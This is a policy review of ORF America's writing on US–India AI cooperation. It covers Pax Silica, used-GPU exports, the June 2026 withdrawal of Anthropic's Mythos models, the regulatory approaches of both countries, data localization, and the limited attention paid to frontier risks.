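Pax Silica, the American-led grouping on AI supply chains, was meant to give partners a more settled arrangement. When it launched in December 2025, Bean's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* supported the goal but criticized the execution. The United States had left out India and given Canada, Taiwan and the European Union only guest status. It had approved H200 sales to China the same week, and its tariffs were hurting the countries whose help it wanted. Bean noted that mines and chip plants take five to ten years to pay off, while the administration had three years left. He suggested that Washington offer partners firm commitments, such as a 20-year Pentagon contract to buy gallium, a metal used in chips, from a new plant in Canada or Australia.

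India joined in February 2026. Its interim trade framework with the United States, reached the same month, at least partly addressed two of Bean's complaints, while the H200 sales continued.

By the summer Bean was more favorable. The grouping had grown to 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean called it the best-placed initiative of its kind, despite its non-binding terms and uneven membership. Its flexible structure lets Washington tailor its arrangement with each partner to what that partner can supply. But he found "few tangible outcomes" and asked for investments, contracts to buy minerals, construction starts or money from Congress by the first anniversary in December 2026.

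The clearest results at that point were the Foundry School training program and PaxPass, the cargo-verification system. PaxPass is to start in Panama and include India in its second phase. Bean puts the funding request at $50 billion, but Helberg announced $50 million in June, which is much more plausible for a pilot. A proposed industrial park in the Philippines still needed final agreements with companies. A planned investment fund involving Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala had yet to show any success.

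India has since also signed the San Francisco Declaration, but Bean was not asking for another declaration. Membership in Pax Silica has also brought limited protection from American controls. Singapore was a member from the start and was still on the November list.

### Used chips for India

Recommendation B5 would let American companies sell India GPUs that are no longer profitable to run in the United States, such as A100s and H100s that are three to five years old. SCSP and ORF America argue that these chips are good enough for many Indian uses, especially small, specialized models. The Indian prime minister's office could set up a working group to write import rules and technical standards, then test the idea in a field such as education or agriculture.

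The economics could work, because a school system that needs a tutoring model in Marathi does not need the fastest chip on the market, and an American owner would rather sell an old chip than scrap it. But the Compact gives no prices, and the purchase price is only part of the cost, since older chips use more electricity for the same work and are more likely to fail. The proposal also lists reduced electronic waste as a benefit, although much of that waste would arise later, in India.

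Import delays could also undo the savings. Jaishankar and Bean write in *Overcoming Hurdles in U.S.-India AI Infrastructure Cooperation* that India's approvals for technology hardware can take four or five months. Importers may need clearance from the standards bureau, the foreign trade directorate and the information technology department, and duties on refurbished chips add uncertainty.

If a used chip has three useful years left, a five-month approval delay takes up about 14% of that time. The buyer gets 31 months of work instead of 36, so each month of use costs about 16% more. A new chip with a six-year life would lose only 7% to the same delay. Slow approvals are therefore especially damaging for cheap used hardware, and B5 will achieve little unless India speeds them up first.

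Jaishankar and Bean warn that Vietnam, Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore have dealt with these problems better and are competing for the same investment. The November rule has reduced their advantage a little, since three of the four now face American license requirements. But American-owned companies are exempt, so the biggest investors, such as Microsoft and Google, have little new reason to choose India instead.

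### The June 2026 withdrawal

Until 2026, American export controls on AI mainly concerned chips. That changed with models that are unusually good at hacking. On April 7 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. The company limited access to about 40 organizations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. All were American except Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

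The Indian government began talks with Anthropic, and in early June India became one of the first countries to receive expanded access to Mythos, but it lost that access days later. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to an October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The order on one of them, Fable 5, covered all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, Bhandari reports. Access returned on July 1.

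The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but an Indian bank that had started using Mythos to find security flaws in its software would have had to stop partway through. Jaishankar and Bean, writing that week, said the order raised concerns about American reliability and dependence on American AI. They proposed reviving a high-technology dialogue between the two governments that would cover export controls, digital trade and cybersecurity. They also addressed India's wider wish to control its own technology, observing that even the United States depends on other countries for chip manufacturing, talent and data. They said India should keep this in mind when it considers local content rules for global companies. American dependence is more balanced, however, because foreign chip factories need American designs, equipment and customers, whereas Anthropic can do without India more easily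 than India can replace Anthropic's best model.

A month earlier, Chaudhuri (2026) had made a more ambitious proposal in *Securing Access to Frontier AI*, an ORF article that ORF America republished. It called for a "Trusted AI Corridor", in which the two governments and the AI companies would agree in advance on the assurances Indian users must give. The companies could then legally share their most capable models with those users. Chaudhuri, a vice president at ORF, expected treaty allies such as Japan and Britain to get access first because they already have procedures for handling controlled American technology. India is not a treaty ally, and its past requests for jet engines and drones succeeded only after the White House pushed for them.

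The corridor would help with slow or uncertain approvals, but it might not have helped in June, when the order applied to foreigners in general. To prevent a repeat, the agreement would need to limit Washington's power to suspend access, for example by requiring notice or letting existing users finish urgent security work. Chaudhuri proposes no such limit and relies instead on India's bargaining power. He argues that if American companies want the Indian market, they and their government have a reason to keep India supplied.

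Official assurances have stayed general. When it released the November rule, BIS (2026) said the United States was committed to the worldwide adoption of its technology "for legitimate commercial purposes", a phrase that leaves Washington to decide which purposes are legitimate.

India could also make itself a more useful partner. Bhandari argues that testing institutes and stronger corporate security might have earned India earlier access to Mythos, and says it has begun to address the gaps in its ability to evaluate advanced models safely. Britain's experience fits this argument, though Britain is also one of America's closest allies. A capable Indian institute would be useful anyway, because it could check foreign models before hospitals or banks rely on them.

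### Does the American stack strengthen India or expose it?

Exporting the whole AI stack has been official US policy since July 2025, and ORF America's authors mostly want India to take part. Box's *A Deeper Dive* gave one of the program's few warnings about this approach. "Monocultures are risky," she wrote, adding that a well-coordinated international system with backups might be stronger. She also worried that selling complete packages could discourage innovation in the countries that bought them.

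The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region that grows a single crop. Indian banks that all relied on one American fraud-detection model would run a similar risk.

Bhandari argues against dependence on economic grounds. By late 2025, India had assembled about 38,000 GPUs for its national AI program, above its original target of 10,000, but it bought them abroad. Their price depends on tariffs, export controls and demand from American technology companies. Even if India shares this compute fairly among startups and universities, it may still be too expensive. American developers could also favor their own applications over those of Indian companies that use their models.

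Some Indian defense companies are already hedging by building software that can run on older or domestic chips as well as Nvidia's, according to Just Security. This may make it harder for Indian and American drones to share data during joint operations at sea.

Chaudhuri gives the best reply to Box. India has no equal alternative yet, so refusing American models would mean using worse ones now to avoid an interruption that might never come. He considers using proprietary Chinese models for sensitive security work close to reckless, given India's disputed border with China. Indian companies can also build useful products on American models today and use the income to fund domestic models.

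The gap in quality has narrowed since Chaudhuri put comparable Chinese models seven to 18 months behind. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that by December 2026 the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best closed models on general tests. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best downloadable American model, about six months behind on Raschka's measure, gives India an option without the political problems of a Chinese one.

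The danger also differs between hardware and models. A GPU installed in Hyderabad keeps working if the US government stops further sales, whereas a model that runs on an American company's servers can become unavailable the same day. Using several American suppliers protects India if one company fails, but not if the US government restricts them all. A downloaded model running on servers in India avoids that risk, though its quality is somewhat lower.

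India can therefore gain from the American stack without depending on it for everything. A company that loses its best coding assistant for three weeks will work more slowly, but a payment system that loses its fraud detection may have to either block honest customers or let thieves through. The payment system therefore needs a tested backup that no foreign government can withdraw.

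## AI regulation, data rules and digital sovereignty

ORF America's authors differ on how far to rely on regulation and how far to rely on organizations' own understanding of AI risk. A bank, for example, will keep a tested backup for its AI if a regulator requires one or if its managers understand the risk. Sarah Box maps the choices facing American policymakers without arguing for a law. Katherine Salinas believes weak regulation is already hurting people. Manish Thakre, an independent consultant, wants public officials to become better buyers. The Compact mainly calls for compatible American and Indian rules, so that companies can work in both countries.

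### Laws, informed users and better buyers

In *The Road Ahead for U.S. Policy on Artificial Intelligence*, Box assessed U.S. AI policy in spring 2025, after Trump had revoked the Biden administration's main order on AI safety. Box suggested that policy might change less than people expected, because both administrations wanted more AI skills and stronger American leadership. Box also called for quick clarity about the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. NIST had written a voluntary guide to managing AI risks that large companies were starting to use, and it housed the AI Safety Institute, which tested models for national security dangers. The Trump administration kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

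Box also thought the states might act if Washington did not. California's legislature had passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from deploying large models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor vetoed it, but Box expected later versions to influence regulation elsewhere. In September 2025 California enacted a lighter successor, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. Congress had not enacted the proposal when AGORA collected the text in July.

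Salinas is more alarmed in the article *In the absence of AI regulation, AI literacy is necessary*. Salinas cites NIST research in which most facial recognition software was 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify Black and Asian people than white people, and says such errors have led to wrongful arrests. An AI model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 67% of the patients who developed it.

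Salinas mainly recommends wider public understanding of AI, along with more teaching of ethics, which only one in ten AI and data science courses covers in any meaningful way. This remedy does not fit the harms, because understanding machine learning does not help a patient with undetected sepsis, and a man arrested on a false match learns about the software too late. In each case, the hospital or the police needed to test the system before using it.

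In *Middleware Solutions*, Salinas proposes a legal duty for social media feeds rather than AI models. Platforms would have to give users "middleware", software that lets them change how an algorithm ranks posts and see how credible a news source is. A user could ask for more posts from friends and fewer from unknown accounts. Salinas prefers this to removing the platforms' legal immunity for what users post, which could stifle innovation, and to requiring political balance, which would invite government censorship.

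The credibility ratings are the weak part, because somebody has to decide which outlets deserve trust. If the platform decides, it keeps much of the power Salinas wants to give to users. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama has promoted a version in which outside companies supply the filters and users choose among them. That would spread the power more widely, though many people never change their default settings.

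Thakre's *AI Deployment by Cities Carries Benefits, But Needs Safeguards* starts with the city official who signs the contract. Vendors often disclose little about how a model works or what data it uses, and they may change the model after the sale. Thakre cites a 2023 study of 170 local governments, only 16% of which had published an AI policy. In 2017, Rotterdam introduced a system to detect welfare fraud that disproportionately flagged women, young parents and people who spoke little Dutch. The city did not suspend it until 2021.

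Thakre wants cities to train their procurement staff, have several departments review a purchase, and bring in independent experts before a system goes into use. Thakre also wants contracts to cover later updates. San José asks vendors for fact sheets and keeps a public register of the algorithms it uses. It also helped found the GovAI Coalition, where public agencies share templates so that smaller cities do not have to write their own.

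This is the most practical of the three approaches. In NIST's 2019 tests, error rates varied greatly between facial recognition algorithms, so a police department that compared products could avoid much of the harm Salinas describes without waiting for a new law. But procurement only affects what governments buy. In one of Thakre's own examples, San Diego needed a 2025 ordinance to stop private landlords from using rent-pricing software that uses competitors' private data.

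### What Washington asks of AI companies

The July 2025 AI Action Plan favored fewer rules. It proposed regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI tools under relaxed rules, and a review of regulations that might slow AI down. It also proposed that federal agencies buy large language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias".

As Box noted when the plan came out, it still covered safety but in different language. The renamed center would work on evaluations, interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and keeping AI systems under control. Other actions would help courts deal with deepfakes and add AI to existing incident response plans. The plan had no deadlines. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations and describes the response as a mix of model evaluations, new standards, requests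 for information and executive actions.

Trump set up a more specific process on June 2, 2026, in an executive order published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It has three steps:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
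2. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The government and the developer choose partners for early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses.

The order creates no licensing requirement, and its threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but useful for designing a pathogen could fall outside it. The administration finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from an advocacy group for AI regulation, urged Trump in September to release it. There is good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, because developers could train for a published test and attackers could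 learn from it, but there seems to be less reason to keep the procedure secret. The word "voluntary" also means less now that Anthropic's models have been forcibly withdrawn, which happened ten days after the order.

On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which appears as SpaceX in later lists. The accord calls for technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that it is "morally binding" and leaves room for later legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes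 the terms less generously as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The companies have since agreed to deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each is to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards and aim to have an independent board committee meet. But the commitments remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. A company could meet the December requirement on auditing by signing a contract with an auditor.

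### What New Delhi requires

India has also avoided a general AI law. The AI governance guidelines that its electronics ministry issued in November 2025 rely on existing laws, voluntary commitments and targeted amendments to fill gaps. They provide for a group to coordinate ministries, a committee of experts, a national database of AI incidents and a role for India's AI Safety Institute in testing and research. One of their seven principles puts responsible innovation ahead of caution, other things being equal. The ministry had taken a stricter approach in March 2024, when it told companies to get government permission before releasing undertested models, but it dropped the demand within two weeks.

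Under India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, a company generally needs a person's consent, or one of a few other legal grounds, to process personal data. Fines can reach 2.5 billion rupees (nearly $30 million). The law does not cover data that people have made public themselves, which leaves AI developers a large supply of training material. The government can also exempt its own agencies. Under the rules of November 2025, most company duties begin in May 2027.

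In February 2026, India added binding rules that require platforms to label AI-generated images, audio and video, and to remove unlawful material within three hours of an official order. India therefore regulates what companies do with data and content, while the US government's strongest power is its control over who may receive a chip or a model.

Sharma also observes that the United States prefers voluntary, industry-led standards, while India builds its rules into national platforms. An Indian payment app, for example, must meet the National Payments Corporation's technical requirements before it can connect to UPI, so those requirements bind every company that wants UPI's customers, even without an AI statute. Sharma believes the two approaches can work together and proposes joint centers to test high-risk systems, such as financial algorithms. Shared testing is realistic, but it will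 be harder to get the operator of a national platform to accept a foreign certificate in place of its own checks.

### The Compact's policy pillar

Under Recommendation D1, NIST and the Bureau of Indian Standards would run a council, with advice from companies and civil society, to agree on standards for testing and certifying the safety and cybersecurity of AI. The council would update its priorities every year and explore mutual recognition, under which each country would accept the other's tests, so an American company that had passed a security test in California would not have to repeat it in Bengaluru.

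It is unclear what the certificates would cover. The executive summary mentions certification of models and applications, but the recommendation mentions tests of "deployers", the organizations that put AI to use. The difference matters to an Indian hospital because a certificate that an American clinic manages its AI well does not show that a diagnostic model works on Indian patients. Sharma suggests building on ISO/IEC 42001, which has the same limitation because it is an international standard for how an organization manages AI.

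Under D2, the two governments would write a framework for sharing datasets that removes legal barriers, respects each country's rules on where data must stay, and treats health records separately. These aims conflict if data has to cross borders, so the drafters suggest a federated system. For example, an American and an Indian bank that wanted a better model for detecting fraud would each train it on their own customers' records and send each other only the resulting adjustments to the model. The records would stay in their own country, although a skilled attacker can sometimes infer private details from the adjustments.

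The proposed pilot would combine American and Indian weather data to improve food security. The project is useful, but much of the American data is already freely available and none of it contains personal financial information, so its success would be little evidence of how data sharing would work in more difficult cases.

D3 calls for rules on who owns, licenses and profits from jointly developed AI. Partners such as a startup in Pune and a laboratory in Texas would benefit from knowing this before they begin. The proposal to explore new property rights in datasets is riskier, because small companies and researchers would have to pay for more of their data. The European Union created such a right for databases in 1996, but in a 2005 review the European Commission could not show that the right had increased database production.

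D5 would put guidance on export controls, investment screening and AI regulation on one website. India's finance ministry and Invest India would run the Indian side. The electronics and home ministries have no named role, although Jaishankar and Bean complain that these ministries' notices are not always consistent. The website would help small exporters find conflicting notices, but someone would still have to reconcile them.

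### Can a campaign against "anti-AI narratives" be impartial?

Under D4, the two labor ministries would run a public campaign about AI and jobs, the safety of "narrow AI" (systems built for particular tasks) and the idea that AI augments human intelligence. SCSP and ORF America write that the campaign would counter "anti-AI narratives" and present the US–India partnership as "the ethical and trustworthy choice". The ministries would measure public sentiment before and after it.

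A campaign designed this way cannot inform the public impartially, because its conclusion is chosen in advance. If the Compact's annual labor forecast (C1) predicted heavy job losses in Indian call centers, the ministries would have to choose between publicizing the finding and promoting the message that AI augments workers, and measuring sentiment would give them an incentive to promote the message.

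The drafters promise "data-led communication" about safety practices and retraining, and say the campaign should help frame AI's burdens as well as its benefits. People need much of this information, but their concern is not simply a misunderstanding. In the surveys Box cites, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 59% worried about too little federal oversight, and over 70% of both Democrats and Republicans supported standards for safety testing. A government could answer these worries better by publishing test results and incident reports, including bad ones. It could then measure whether people knew more about AI, regardless of their opinion of it.

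### Data localization and digital sovereignty

The Compact and the two governments differ more over control than over whether to pass an AI law.

| | Compact | United States | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | No AI law proposed | No general federal AI law; state laws and export controls | No general AI law; binding data and content rules |
| Testing before release | Joint standards for testing and certification | Voluntary government access, based on hacking ability | No general requirement |
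| Standards | Joint council and mutual recognition | Mostly voluntary and industry-led | Often built into national platforms |
| Data localization | Share data while respecting local rules | No general requirement; limits on bulk transfers to China and some others | Payment data must stay; government may restrict other data |
| Sovereignty | Combine the two countries' strengths | Export American AI but keep control over access | Build domestic capacity and reduce dependence |

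Digital sovereignty is a state's aim to control the data, infrastructure and technology it depends on. Data localization requires companies to store or process data inside the country, and local content rules require them to make or buy part of a product there. Jaishankar and Bean accept sovereignty as "a natural impulse" but criticize how India applies it. Technology companies rely on finely tuned international supply chains, so a strict local content rule could delay a data center while its owner looked for an Indian supplier that might not exist. India's new policies are also not always feasible and need constant clarification. Jaishankar and Bean propose that the two governments discuss how to define and apply localization and sovereignty requirements.

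Their case on local content is persuasive. They are less specific on localization, and don't name a rule they would change or estimate what such a rule costs. India has relaxed its position. The 2023 act allows transfers abroad unless the government restricts a particular country. The 2025 rules, however, let the government require large data companies to keep specified kinds of personal data in India. A company planning a data center has to guess which kinds, and this supports the complaint about uncertainty.

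In April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India ordered payment companies to store payment data only in India, so that supervisors would have full access to it. A government-appointed committee led by the retired judge B. N. Srikrishna added other arguments for localization that year: easier law enforcement, protection from foreign surveillance, less reliance on undersea cables and support for a domestic AI industry.

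Supervision is the best of these reasons. An inspector tracing a payment fraud may need records that day, and a request through a foreign court can take months. The surveillance argument is weaker because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data that an American company controls, even if it is stored abroad. Jaishankar and Bean note that Amazon's cloud division hosts many parts of India's digital public infrastructure. Encryption with keys held only in India would protect the data better than location alone. Localization also does not give Indian startups any right to use the data.

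The United States also restricts data transfers. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has limited bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to China and several other countries, so American negotiators would find it hard to object to every Indian control on principle.

Jaishankar and Bean's position also does not simply follow the interests of ORF America's largest known donor, Reliance. Its chairman, Mukesh Ambani, called in 2019 for Indians to own and control India's data, but Reliance now has interests on both sides because it is building a data center in Gujarat with Meta.

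### Severe risks from frontier models

Some researchers worry that advanced AI could help people make biological or chemical weapons, or that a system could act on its own in ways its operators cannot stop (often called loss of control). ORF America devotes little of its technology writing to these dangers.

Box's background paper comes closest. It mentions "existential" worries about human agency and control, the AI Safety Institute's work on chemical and biological models, and SB 1047. But it presents these as policy background and does not assess how likely the risks are or which safeguards would work. Box's later commentary has one sentence on the Action Plan's research on control and interpretability.

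The Compact addresses safety through testing standards, cybersecurity and red-teaming of military AI, but does not mention loss of control or biological weapons. Salinas and Thakre write about present harms such as bias and bad procurement, while Jaishankar and Bean treat the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models as a problem of American reliability. None of the roughly 50 publication descriptions on ORF America's program page mentions loss of control or AI-enabled biological weapons, but most are only a sentence or two long, so the full papers may say more.

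Much of the program's work concerns trade, chips and diplomacy, and a two-page commentary has to leave things out, so these omissions do not show that its writers consider the risks unimportant. The gap matters most in the Compact, because it calls for the two countries to develop, test and export powerful AI together. India's governance guidelines list loss of control among the risks of AI. The standards council in D1 could take up the subject, but the Compact gives no role to either country's specialist AI testing body, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation or India's AI Safety Institute. Adding them would bring in the officials whose job is to find out what a new model can do before hospitals, banks or armies depend on it.
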